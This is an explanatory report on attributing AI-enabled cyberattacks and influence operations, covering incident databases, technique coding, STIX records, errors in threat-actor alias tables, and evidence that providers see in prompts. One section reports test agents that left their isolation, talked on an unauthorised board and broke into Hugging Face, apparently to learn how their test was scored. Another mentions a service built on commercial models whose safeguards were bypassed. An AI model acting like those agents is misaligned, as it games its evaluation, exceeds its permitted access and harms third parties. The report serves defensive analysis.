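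Editors can create duplicates by entering the same person or organisation under two spellings. Software suggests pairs with similar names, and an editor compares their histories before merging them. The retired entry then redirects to the one that remains. Atherton and McGregor warn that similar names may belong to a company and its product, or to a parent company and its subsidiary. Editors can't undo a merge with the ordinary tools, so reversing a mistaken one may require restoring part of the database.

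The database will also omit many cases that AI providers report. It accepts near misses, but usually only when something outside the AI system prevented the harm. Anthropic's block of the request for help altering the chikungunya virus probably wouldn't qualify on its own, because the classifier that blocked it was a built-in safeguard that worked as intended. If the same people later succeeded with another company's model, the database might contain only the later event.

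The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates most of this work. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service first groups articles about the same event. Language models then select the events in which AI caused harm or plausibly could have, and use three of the articles to write a summary and other details of each event. For each new event, the system finds the ten events already in the monitor with the most similar summaries, and a language model decides whether to group the new event with any of them.

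The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. This rule works less well for espionage than for car crashes, because investigators may take weeks to publish. For example, Anthropic described its part of the hotel Wi-Fi case about six weeks after Microsoft did. Editors of the AI Incident Database could attach both reports to one incident, while the OECD's monitor would probably show two events. The OECD lists details including the type of harm, its severity and the country where the event happened, but not the perpetrator. Someone searching by country for Russia wouldn't find a Russian attack on hotels elsewhere unless they also searched the text.

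MIT runs an incident tracker that reuses the AI Incident Database's reports. A language model sorts them into categories, including "entity" (whether a human or an AI caused the harm) and "intent" (whether the harm was deliberate). The AI Incident Database had six reports on the Hong Kong bank fraud and described the culprits as a transnational ring. That detail is lost in MIT's categories, where the ring would be a human acting intentionally, as would an intelligence service or a teenager working alone. The categories are useful for counting how many severe harms were deliberate, but not for finding other crimes by the same ring.

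The AIAAIC repository covers "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies" and has separate columns for developers and deployers. Its entries are harder to match by event, because a controversy may have no single date or victim. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists AIAAIC as one of five databases. CSET also notes that incident databases depend mostly on public submissions, volunteer data entry and irregular donations, which limits how much anyone can check for duplicates.

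### What 832 banned accounts can link

Analysts can also group cases by technique. Guru, Moix and Klein did this in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) with 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched the techniques in each summary to codes in the ATT&CK catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques. They included only accounts with enough detail to code, so the results may not represent everyone Anthropic banned. Anything a summary left out is also missing from the data.

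The study treats each account as one actor, but it doesn't report whether some people had several. A person who rotated through 29 accounts, as the fake-news operator in Bangladesh did, could count as 29 actors.

The coded data can show how attackers' use of AI is changing, even when the attackers are unidentified. Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Attackers used Claude less for phishing and more for finding accounts inside a network they had already entered. In the data, 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others on the same network, and these accounts had higher risk scores than average. Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to detect techniques associated with high risk, which did not require identifying the people behind the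 54 accounts.

The same codes are much worse at showing that two accounts belong to one actor. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware. An unrelated account therefore has a two-in-three chance of having done so too, and a match on malware development can raise the odds of a common actor by a factor of at most 1.5. Only 6.5% of the accounts attempted lateral movement, so a match on that could raise the odds by a factor of up to 15. That would be useful alongside other evidence, but far from conclusive.

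A longer list of techniques doesn't necessarily make an account distinctive. The median account used 16. GTG-1002, the Chinese group behind the AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, used 30, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues gave the group the maximum risk score because it had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence and choose the next step itself. ATT&CK has no code for this, so a search by technique would miss the case's most unusual feature. Anthropic is discussing possible additions with MITRE.

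An actor may also have one profile in a provider's data and another in a vendor's. Attackers in Anthropic's data mostly used Claude for preparation, such as writing and disguising malware, and lateral movement made up only 0.7% of the observations. A vendor investigating a victim's network would see more of the later stages. The provider's and vendor's lists of techniques could therefore have little in common even for the same attack. Outsiders can't test this with Anthropic's data, because the company removed the details that would identify individual accounts.

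### How well techniques identify a group

In its 2020 description of how ATT&CK works, MITRE recommends against attributing activity from techniques alone, because many groups use the same ones. It still wants analysts to record techniques from unattributed attacks, since these show how attackers behave. It also tells them to record a technique only if the source states it or nothing else could explain what happened.

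Some techniques don't even show that an attack took place. *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025) gives the example of looking up a computer's network settings. Intruders do this, but so do technicians fixing a connection.

Identifying the user of a newly banned account is much harder than choosing from a short list of actors. Malpedia alone lists 800 groups, and the user may not belong to any of them. Several machine-learning studies report results that seem to contradict MITRE's advice but may not carry over to this harder task. *A Machine Learning based Empirical Evaluation of Cyber Threat Actors* (2023) reports 95% accuracy for models trained on techniques and similar behaviour, compared with 40% for models trained on indicators such as IP addresses. *Cyber Threat Hunting* (2025) cites earlier programs with accuracies of 94% and 95%, but the first covered 36 actors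 and the second only 10.

Van der Horst and colleagues used real investigations, and their results were much worse. They coded the techniques in 27 reports by a European security company on ransomware attacks in 2023. To compare two reports, they divided the number of techniques that appeared in both by the number in the shorter list. Pairs of reports on the same ransomware group had an average overlap of 0.37. When they pooled each group's techniques and compared the groups, the average was 0.21. BlackCat and LockBit had an overlap of 0.65, which is higher than the average between two attacks by BlackCat (0.56) or two by LockBit (0.41).

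These comparisons aren't exactly alike, because pooled lists are longer, and only five groups had more than one report. But a separate test also found that the groups' attacks didn't form distinct clusters. One likely reason is that many ransomware groups rent their software to affiliates, who bring their own methods and may work for several groups. Groups also change their names after police action or sanctions, and former members take their methods with them.

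The 20 investigators whom van der Horst and colleagues interviewed mostly relied on more concrete evidence, namely the ransom note, the channel for contacting the attackers, the website where the attackers publish stolen data, and the servers. This goes against the popular Pyramid of Pain model, which ranks techniques above such indicators because techniques are harder for attackers to change. But a contact address that lasts only a few weeks can point to a single group during that time.

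Saha and colleagues combined ATT&CK with Malpedia, then added the software flaws each group had exploited and further techniques from the underlying reports. Even with this extra data, 64% of groups had no unique behaviour. Half the groups in ATT&CK have 14 or fewer listed techniques, which is fewer than the median account in Anthropic's study. Techniques can also be copied. In *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), AI agents imitated five known groups, and 55–80% of the techniques they used matched those groups' official profiles.

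Techniques are therefore useful for finding similar attacks but are poor evidence of who carried them out. A database that links two cases by technique should label the link as a similarity, so that nobody mistakes it for a claim about the actor.

### Keeping events, clusters and actors apart

A database can link incidents to an activity cluster without naming the actor behind it. Anthropic connects the hotel Wi-Fi attacks with the theft of identity records from a North African government because it thinks the same people were responsible. The two intrusions had different victims and aims, so a database that recorded only events and techniques could easily miss the connection. Linking both events to the cluster GTG-20006 would record the connection and leave open whether that cluster belongs to Midnight Blizzard.

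The main format for such records is STIX, short for Structured Threat Information Expression. The standards body OASIS maintains it, and MITRE publishes ATT&CK in it. STIX has separate entry types for campaigns, "intrusion sets" (roughly, activity clusters) and threat actors. It also has entry types for techniques, indicators and real-world identities, such as government agencies. Each link between entries is a separate record that can include an author, a date and a confidence value from 0 to 100.

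For example, Citizen Lab investigated a 2025 phishing campaign that targeted app-specific passwords, and Google attributed the campaign to UNC6293. A STIX record of the case might contain these links:

| From | Link | To | Who made the judgement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The phishing campaign | uses | Phishing, an ATT&CK technique | Citizen Lab | None given |
| The phishing campaign | attributed to | UNC6293, an intrusion set | Google | None given |
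| UNC6293 | attributed to | APT29, a threat actor | Google | 15 in June 2025, 50 by summer 2026 |
| APT29 | attributed to | SVR, an identity | US and UK governments | None given |

Google stated its confidence in words, first as low and later as moderate. The numbers come from a scale in the STIX standard that converts low to 15, medium to 50 and high to 85. They represent Google's judgement, not match probabilities calculated from the evidence.

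When Google became more confident in its attribution to APT29, an analyst would have had to change only one link. If Google withdrew the attribution, the analyst could revoke that link and keep the campaign, the technique and the cluster. A defender who only wants to block the phishing can ignore the last two rows, which matter mainly to diplomats.

STIX also lets other organisations attach an opinion to an entry or a link, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The security firm ESET could attach an opinion disputing Microsoft's pairing of FamousSparrow with Salt Typhoon.

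The confidence value is optional in STIX, though, and an intrusion set or threat actor can have a simple list of aliases with no source or confidence for each one. An organisation could therefore reproduce all the problems of an alias table in STIX. Version 2.1, from 2021, also has only a placeholder entry for incidents, with little more than a name and a description, so an AI incident database would have to add its own fields for the AI system and the harm.

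### When no person chose the attack

All these records assume that a person or organisation decided to attack someone. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. People at OpenAI had set up the test, but no person chose to attack Hugging Face.

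Under the AI Incident Database's definitions, OpenAI would be both the developer and the deployer, because it built the agents and was operating them. That is accurate, but editors also list criminals as deployers, so a reader could take the entry to mean that OpenAI attacked Hugging Face on purpose. In MIT's categories, the entity would presumably be an AI. The intent is harder to classify, because the agents pursued the break-in and the company didn't. STIX defines threat actors as people or organisations believed to have malicious intent, which doesn't clearly describe either the agents or OpenAI.

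Entering "unknown" would be wrong, since investigators know whose agents they were. Entering only "AI" would leave out the company that could switch the agents off. It would be clearer to split the actor field into several questions, which also separate this case from one in which people used an AI to attack their chosen targets:

| Question | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Who was operating the AI? | A Chinese group | OpenAI |
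| What carried out most of the attack? | Claude Code | About 700 OpenAI agents |
| Did a person choose the targets? | Yes | No |
| Which company could cut off the AI? | Anthropic | OpenAI |

A single cluster with OpenAI as its operator would also describe the activity better than 700 separate actors, because the company was running all the agents in one test. If some of the agents had attacked another platform during the same test, analysts could link the second attack to that cluster without claiming that anyone had planned either one.

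For Hugging Face's defenders, the indicators and techniques would have been useful whether the intruders were people or software. But they would also have needed to know quickly who was operating the agents, to ask OpenAI to stop them. The operator's identity also matters in court. According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. That allegation doesn't require anyone at OpenAI to have intended the attack.

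## How often alias tables join different actors

Readers who need an actor's other names can look them up in a published alias table, and some security products now show aliases too. Cloudflare's *Threat actor identification with "also known as" aliases* (2026) announced such a feature for the company's Security Center.

Nobody seems to have measured how many published aliases are wrong. Roa and colleagues came closest by combining eight alias tables, looking at which names ended up together, and tracing some of the strangest results to single entries.

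### How the study grouped names

Roa and colleagues gathered their 3,287 names from 15 public sources. Microsoft, Unit 42, Secureworks and MITRE each publish one of the eight alias tables. The others come from Malpedia, MISP, a community spreadsheet called APT Groups and Operations, and Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA).

Before comparing the names by computer, Roa and colleagues accounted for misspellings such as "Kimsuki" for Kimsuky, ignored capitals, spaces and dashes, and treated "The Gorgon Group" and "Gorgon Group" as one name. They then matched 1,307 names to vendors, using the vendors' naming patterns and checking the results by hand. They could not match the other 1,980 (60%) to any vendor, so a reader who doubts one of those names may not know whom to ask.

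Finally, they drew a graph with each name as a point and each alias entry as a line between two points, then grouped names into one set if any chain of lines connected them. If Microsoft pairs A with B, and MISP pairs B with C, then A and C are in the same set, although neither organisation has compared them.

Of the resulting 977 sets, 90% contain four or fewer names. The 62% with a single name can't contain a false merge, though some may be false splits if the actor's other names are in a different set.

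At the other extreme, one set contains more than 500 names, about one in six of all the names in the study. The longest alias list in any of the eight tables has 46 names, so the set is this large only because the method chained many lists together.

Roa and colleagues also measured how much a reader could learn by combining profiles. Malpedia connects six malware families with an actor known as TA416, PKPLUG and two other names. The combined set containing those four names has 81 names and 321 malware families, more than 53 times as many families as Malpedia lists for the actor. The measure counts this increase as information gained even if the 81 names belong to different actors and much of the malware is therefore misattributed.

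### Why famous actors seem to have more names

An actor's number of names correlates strongly with the number of public reports on it (0.92) and the number of vendors that cover it (0.88). The obvious explanation is that more vendors cover a busy actor, and each vendor gives it a different name.

That explanation is probably right in part, but the correlations don't prove it. Roa and colleagues combined the figures for all the names in a set, so a false merge increases both the number of names and the number of reports. Suppose two unrelated actors have 10 names and 50 reports each. If an incorrect alias joins them, they appear in the data as one actor with 20 names and 100 reports, which looks like further evidence that much-studied actors are given more names.

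A few huge sets don't explain the whole pattern. When Roa and colleagues compared ranks instead of raw numbers, the correlation was still 0.83 for both reports and vendors, though for the number of industries an actor had attacked it fell from 0.71 to 0.27. But comparing ranks doesn't remove the effect of false merges on smaller sets. Recalculating the correlations without the doubtful links would show how much of each correlation remains.

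The growth of names over time has a similar problem. Between 2012 and 2018, a few sets grew to 10–20 names, and later to more than 30, while most stayed below three. Under the chaining rule, a new alias can enlarge a set or join two sets but never split one, so mistakes accumulate until someone deletes them.

### One link and 45,600 pairs

The chaining rule makes every name in a set an alias of every other, so a set of n names implies n(n−1)/2 pairs of aliases. Roa and colleagues calculated the number of pairs for the largest set, taking its size as 514 names. A single link connects two parts of that set.

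| | Names | Alias pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole set | 514 | 131,841 |
| Part that includes Lazarus and Andariel | 114 | 6,441 |
| Remaining part | 400 | 79,800 |

Without that link, the two parts contain 86,241 pairs in total, about 35% fewer. The missing 45,600 pairs are all the combinations of one name from each part (114 × 400). No table listed these pairs, which all follow from one entry.

The entry comes from Secureworks, whose profile of Bronze Edison lists "Dark Seoul" as an alias. Other sources use Operation Dark Seoul for an operation usually linked to Lazarus and other North Korean groups. But in the naming scheme in Secureworks' *Threat Groups*, the names of North Korean groups begin with NICKEL, and Bronze Union is a Chinese group, so Bronze Edison is probably Chinese too. Roa and colleagues don't call the entry false, because public information isn't enough to tell whether it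 is. Even if Secureworks had good reason to link Bronze Edison to Dark Seoul, that wouldn't make Lazarus another name for 400 mostly unrelated labels.

Cutting the link solves only part of the problem. The original set includes APT17, APT19, APT41, Axiom and BackdoorDiplomacy, which MITRE lists as five separate groups. The first four are Chinese and BackdoorDiplomacy is not known to be North Korean, so all five probably remain together in the part with 400 names. If so, many of the remaining 79,800 pairs are also false.

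The chaining rule also treats aliases as exact matches, which some of the tables' editors did not intend. MITRE has replaced its heading "Aliases" with "Associated Groups", and it warns that "we do not represent these names as exact overlaps". Two groups that each partly overlap with a third may have nothing in common. For example, ThaiCERT's *Threat Group Cards* (2019) lists Andariel and Bluenoroff as two subgroups of Lazarus. If a table listed both as aliases of Lazarus, the rule would merge them into one group. According to MITRE, some researchers use "Lazarus Group" for all North Korean state-sponsored hacking, so those aliases might be accurate for their reports but wrong for other researchers' reports.

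### How wrong links get into the tables

Alias tables can join two groups by treating the name of an operation as the name of a group. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses the name Grizzly Steppe for activity that its *GRIZZLY STEPPE* (2016) attributes to Russia's civilian and military intelligence services. The full report, which DHS wrote with the FBI, describes two groups breaking into the same political party, APT29 in summer 2015 and APT28 in spring 2016. The graph lists Grizzly Steppe as an alias of both, which merges them. Only MISP links the name to APT29, and without that link the set would split cleanly in two.

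The government's report made this mistake easier by listing groups and malware together. Robert M. Lee, who had worked in US intelligence, complained that the list even included "Powershell Backdoor", a type of tool that many attackers have. He also objected that readers could not tell which information came from the government and which from private companies.

An error like this can spread to reports about AI misuse. If an editor entered Anthropic's GTG-20006 as an alias of Midnight Blizzard, which is another name for APT29, the Grizzly Steppe link would also make it an alias of APT28, a connection Anthropic never suggested.

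ETDA's encyclopedia lists two operations named Operation Daybreak, one by the DarkHotel group in December 2015 and another by APT37, a North Korean group, in March 2016. Both exploited flaws in Adobe Flash that were new at the time, so their descriptions look alike. ETDA warns in both entries that the operations are different, but the warning is in a free-text note, and one of the tables that Roa and colleagues used kept only the name. As a result, "Operation Daybreak" became a single point in the graph that linked DarkHotel's aliases to APT37's.

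Each group ran its own Operation Daybreak, so an editor should replace the shared point with two, one for each operation. A more distinctive name would have prevented the collision. According to Security Affairs' *DarkHotel hackers are back targeting Chinese Telecom*, the security firm ThreatBook called a DarkHotel campaign "Operation 8651", after the number of the Flash flaw it exploited. ETDA's entry for DarkHotel's Daybreak lists the same flaw.

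Winnti was the name of a piece of malware and also became the name of a group. It is harder to disentangle because many links in the graph connect it with the groups that used the malware, so removing one link changes little. One table, for instance, connects the "Winnti Umbrella" with Axiom based on reports from 2015. MITRE now judges that Axiom and Winnti Group appear to be distinct, because their techniques and targets differ.

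Cleaning the names can hide such mix-ups. Roa and colleagues treat "Black Energy" and "Black Energy Group" as spellings of one name, but BlackEnergy is also malware, and the word "Group" may be the only sign that a report means the people rather than the program. Symantec's *Relentless Force* (2025) is more careful. It puts three groups, Blackfly, Grayfly and Redfly, under the heading "The APT41 Nexus" and lists the malware ShadowPad separately as a shared resource.

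Provisional names can stay in use. One set contains UNC2630, TEMP.Bottle and APT5, which are all names Mandiant used as its understanding of the group developed, and MITRE still lists UNC2630 under APT5. Grouping these names isn't an error, but counting them to measure how much vendors disagree would overstate the disagreement, because one vendor coined all three.

### What would give an error rate

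These cases show that false merges happen and how far one can spread, but not how often they happen. Roa and colleagues accepted every public alias as correct and had no list of true identities to check the result against. They also looked for mistakes in the largest sets, where they were most likely to find some, so the share of bad links there is weak evidence about the rest.

To estimate the rate, researchers could draw a random sample of links and ask the firms that hold the evidence to re-examine them. The firms would answer "same actor", "part of", "partial overlap", "different" or "can't tell", and could keep the evidence private. If 15 out of 300 links turned out to join different actors, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with an uncertainty range of roughly 3–8%. Microsoft and CrowdStrike already did much of this work for the actors they matched, and counting the older aliases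 they rejected would be a useful start.

Even a low rate of wrong links could matter a great deal. Joining 514 names into one set takes at least 513 links, so if 1% of links were wrong, about five of them would be wrong in that set. The survey should therefore report both the share of links that are wrong and the share of alias pairs that depend on wrong links. It would also need a sample of unlinked names to estimate false splits.

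Later research has tested programs that link names, but it has not tested the published tables. *BEACON* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 reports from 31 publishers, organised into 33 groups of reports on the same or closely related threats. Two experts labelled each group, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. Its program proposes a match if two names have similar spellings or meanings, or if the reports associate them with at least two of the same techniques. A language model then checks the evidence for each proposed match.

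To check for chains, Li and colleagues also have the language model judge whether several names are all the same before the program merges them. On the harder cases, where the names differed, 95% of the program's links agreed with the experts', and it found 71% of the links the experts had made. A program that compared only the names' meanings was right 56% of the time. Across all the names, missed merges were about ten times as common as false ones. For example, the program failed to merge SPIKEDWINE with APT29, another name for the same actor, and wrongly merged Microsoft's Storm-1175 and Storm-0506.

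This suggests that checking whole sets can keep false merges rare. But the test covered malware, campaigns, products and organisations as well as actors, so the 95% doesn't apply to actors alone, let alone to alias tables. The experts worked from reports without the vendors' private evidence, so they could repeat a vendor's mistake. The program also compared only reports within each small group, where two shared techniques are stronger evidence of a match than they would be in a catalogue of hundreds of actors.

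Scoring that accepts aliases can hide doubtful ones. *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026) describes a language model that extracted actors' names from reports. The scoring first counted "Winnti Group" as wrong if the expected answer was APT41. Accepting aliases raised the share of the model's actor names that counted as correct from 39% to 57%. But MITRE says only that APT41 overlaps "at least partially" with Winnti Group, so some of the improvement may come from accepting answers that are only partly right. The dataset covers 86 actor groups and contains 26 aliases that fit more than one of them. Chaining would merge all groups that share one of these aliases.

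Cheng and colleagues found a more serious case in the data supplied with a benchmark. Only three of the nine reports in the set that best matched the Iranian group APT42 belonged there. MITRE notes that other vendors have linked APT42's activity to the group Magic Hound, although the companies that named the two groups track them separately.

### Which links to check first

An editor who combines alias tables should keep the source, date and meaning of each link, because the five links below would look identical in a plain list of aliases.

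| Names | What the link means | Who made the judgement | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grizzly Steppe and APT29 | The group took part in the activity | DHS and the FBI | December 2016 |
| Andariel and Lazarus | Andariel is a subgroup | ThaiCERT | June 2019 |
| UNC2452 and APT29 | Mandiant merged UNC2452 into APT29 | Mandiant | By May 2022 |
| Winnti Group and APT41 | They overlap at least partially | MITRE | Not given |
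| SPIKEDWINE and APT29 | Same actor | Annotators for Li and colleagues | 2026 |

Only the third and fifth links support treating the names as aliases, so only those should form chains. The date matters because editors change their minds. ThaiCERT's 2019 encyclopedia had separate entries for APT37 and ScarCruft, but ETDA's later version treats them as one group, as does MITRE. Links can also turn out to be wrong. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces a description of Saint Bear saying that people had confused it with Ember Bear until an analysis of their behaviour, tools and targets showed two distinct clusters. An editor can undo such a link only if the combined file still shows where it came from. The software described in *Ranked by the Matcher* (2026) keeps the origin and confidence of each statement when it merges reports.

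Editors can't recheck thousands of links at once, so they should start with links that are the only connection between two large sets of names. A computer can find these by removing each link in turn and checking whether the set splits in two. Multiplying the sizes of the two parts gives the number of alias pairs that depend on the link. A link that adds one new name to a set of 400 accounts for 400 pairs, while the Dark Seoul link accounts for 45,600. The Dark Seoul link is therefore worth checking first, even if both are equally likely to be wrong.

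The number of tables that contain a link is a less reliable guide. The Grizzly Steppe link appears in only one table, but so does a correct alias when it is new, and a wrong one can spread to several tables through copying. Searching for links that alone join two sets can also miss errors. If two bad entries connect the same pair of actors, removing either one leaves them joined, so the search flags neither. Winnti has many such connections, and to separate those groups an editor has to check whether "Winnti" in each original report refers to the malware or the people using it.

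## Whether AI use hides or reveals who is acting

An analyst rechecking a doubtful alias has to review the evidence behind it, such as the attackers' tools, language and level of skill. AI weakens several of these clues, because anyone can now use a model to produce code or fluent English that only some groups could produce before. But people who use a company's model also leave that company a record of what they asked for, when, and often why, which can make an operation easier for the provider to trace even when AI has made it harder for the victims.

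### Skill, language and custom tools

Analysts used to infer a lot about attackers from their skill. Attacking dozens of organisations at once with purpose-built tools took many trained people, so the likely culprit was a state or a large criminal group. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation.

One of its examples is GTG-50029, a French speaker who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that this one person had breached at least 14. The attacker exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, wrote a backdoor during an intrusion, and built a search engine for looking up, by name, people linked to a political movement. A few years ago, an analyst would probably have attributed all this to a team. Anthropic thinks the main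 difference between states and other attackers is now their intent.

Public software also makes attackers look alike. PentAGI, which anyone can download, runs AI agents through the stages of an attack. GTG-50029, the French activist, and GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, both used public frameworks of this kind, and they have no known connection. Treating them as one actor because they work in similar ways would repeat the mistake analysts made with Winnti, when they assumed that attackers using the same malware were the same group.

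Custom malware used to be better evidence of who was acting, because it took time to write and groups kept using it. AI makes it quicker to write and replace. GTG-20006's agents, for example, rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, so a file hash identified the actor only until the next version. HONESTCUE, a program that Google found in September 2025, requests code from Gemini each time it runs and executes that code in memory. The generated code never reaches the victim's disk, so investigators have less to compare.

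A single user had submitted many slightly different versions of HONESTCUE to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, and the developer was testing delivery through the chat service Discord. Google concluded that the developer was probably one person or a small group with modest skills, but it could not connect them to any known cluster.

Language errors have also become less useful as clues. Google notes that poor grammar and missing cultural context used to help people spot phishing. Such errors could also hint at the writer's first language. The Iranian group APT42 now uses Gemini to translate text and explain unfamiliar phrases, so its messages need not contain a Persian speaker's mistakes.

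Models leave marks in the text and code they generate, but these show only that someone used AI. For example, Microsoft suspected that ChocoShell was written with AI because its code was tidy and fully commented. Those features do little to identify who wrote it. Attackers also remove the marks. OpenAI found that two unrelated influence operations, "Trolling Stone" and "No Bell", both published articles without the em-dashes that ChatGPT had put in. Removing them left a garbled sentence in one "No Bell" article.

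### Stolen keys and resellers

An API key is a code that lets a program use a company's model and identifies the customer to bill. A thief can sell the key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense. The thief also gains what Anthropic calls "cover", because the activity appears to come from the owner.

GTG-50029 worked for a month using only stolen keys. The actor's software rotated between them, which mixed the attacker's requests with those of the legitimate owners. An investigator who relied on the registered accounts would have blamed several innocent customers for one person's attacks. Anthropic still attributed the campaign to a single French-speaking actor, presumably because the requests had more in common than the accounts did.

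GTG-50020 stole keys for several providers' models from an AI vendor, and its software switched to them automatically. The actor then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days from the same infrastructure. In that case, the servers were better evidence than the keys of whether the attacks were related.

Resellers cause the opposite problem, because they can make many people look like one. The largest cases involve companies that forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. The requests came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. One customer, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with China's army, thought they were using Kimi when they submitted surveillance data from cameras in Chengdu.

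DeepSeek forwarded requests in the same way. Some came from engineers building a case-management system for Chinese police, and others from an IT operator working with data from a Russian defence agency. One request can therefore involve three parties: whoever registered the account, the company that forwarded the request, and the person who wrote it. Attributing the Russian operator's work to DeepSeek would confuse the company that forwarded the requests with the person who wrote them.

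Organisations that use the same accounts may not be cooperating. Some of the fraudulent accounts that Alibaba used to reach Claude had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic takes this as a sign that different organisations often buy access from the same proxy networks.

A reseller's customer may also be a victim. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, sold cheap access to "Claude" that actually connected customers to another company's model. The group's software also stole their real Anthropic logins, which it sold to other resellers. A customer could then appear in Anthropic's records as the source of misuse by someone they had never met.

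### What a provider sees

In February 2026, OpenAI described a ChatGPT user who exposed a Chinese influence operation by asking for help with paperwork. In mid-October 2025, the user had asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister, and the model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which seemed to have gone ahead without ChatGPT.

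The status report claimed that the operation had launched several hashtags, including a Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for that phrase and found a small number of posts on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, starting in late October. Many of the accounts were new, and the posts had hardly any viewers. An outsider was unlikely to have come across the hashtag, so its appearance in the status report is good evidence that the user had inside knowledge of the campaign.

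Other reports by the same user described a website that published dissidents' personal information under the name "pro-Japan exhibition hall". That name appeared in the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in 2024. The user also described a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian. Voice of America had reported in 2023 that such obituaries were spreading online.

OpenAI saw the plan, the progress reports and a claim that 300 people in the user's province did this kind of work, while a social media company would have seen scattered posts that almost nobody read. OpenAI linked the user to Chinese law enforcement. The evidence for the larger claims is weaker, because OpenAI could not verify them all and staff may exaggerate their achievements in reports to superiors.

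AI-generated drafts can connect accounts that look unrelated. In the operation OpenAI calls "Fish Food", a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, generated seven tweets with one prompt. Investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. OpenAI could not confirm how the tweets got there, so the accounts had a common supplier but may not have had the same owner.

Requests can also reveal an attack before it starts. An actor Google calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and login details. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the same actor target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. The match is strong evidence that the research and the phishing were part of the same operation, but Google doesn't know who UNC6418 is.

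Prompts can contradict an operator's cover story. One group of ChatGPT users emailed American officials with offers of paid work, claiming to be from Nimbus Hub Consulting, a company in Hong Kong. OpenAI noticed that they wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China, instead of the Traditional characters used in Hong Kong. It also noted that they kept mainland business hours, but this doesn't contradict their story because Hong Kong is in the same time zone.

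*OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the International Burke Institute, which OpenAI linked to a Russian influence campaign, likewise claimed to be in Israel. The institute also put real researchers' names on work that wasn't theirs, according to *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Outsiders saw the names and the Israeli address, while OpenAI could see ChatGPT accounts that probably came from Russia.

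Some users tell the model who they are. A worker in a Cambodian romance scam gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice. One of the people Anthropic caught compiling files on Asian religious leaders mentioned being an information security officer for the Chinese state. Both took little care in what they told the model, as did the Iranian operators who named their own institutions while using VPNs.

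These cases show that using AI can expose an operator, but they don't show how often it does. Providers can describe only the operators they catch, and operators are easier to identify if they edit their work reports in a foreign company's chatbot. Nobody outside the providers knows how many banned accounts left no such evidence.

### Several models, or a private one

An actor can also divide the work between models. OpenAI says attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation, and each provider then has only part of the record. In the Chinese dating-app fraud that Anthropic reported, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. A second company's model suggested replies for paid human workers and rated faces for attractiveness, while an image model made profile pictures.

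None of these tasks shows the whole fraud. The operator's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic says the deception was not visible within any single exchange. The provider of the image model might have seen only requests for portraits. If each company had reported only what it saw, using its own name for the actor, readers could have counted three actors instead of one.

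The Japanese campaign shows that a refusal can also leave the evidence in separate places. OpenAI had the plan and the later status report, but the posts it found did not appear to come from its models. Anyone who searched only for text written by ChatGPT would have missed those posts.

Actors sometimes reveal which other models they use. The user behind "No Bell", who was probably in Russia, asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. One of the operation's Facebook pages later used a banner apparently made with Gemini. In October 2025, OpenAI described another operation, also probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts for other companies' models. A provider can learn from such requests that more evidence exists, and sometimes which company has it.

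When people download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, the provider has no record of what they ask it. The Chinese operator's reports said that teams in their province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on local machines. OpenAI learned of these trials only because the operator also used ChatGPT for paperwork.

Mali's phone-surveillance system, which could cover about 25 million SIM cards, also runs on local models, so Anthropic can't see whose records intelligence officers ask it to analyse. When someone uses a local model, outsiders can still look for the effects, such as malware on a victim's network or posts on social media, but they can't see the user's prompts, drafts or working hours.

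An actor may be wrong, or lying, about having a private model. Criminals advertised Xanthorox as an independent AI model, but Google found that it relied on commercial models whose safeguards Xanthorox's developers had bypassed. The companies that provide those models may therefore have records of what Xanthorox's customers asked, although the accounts would belong to whoever ran the service.

### Deliberate false clues

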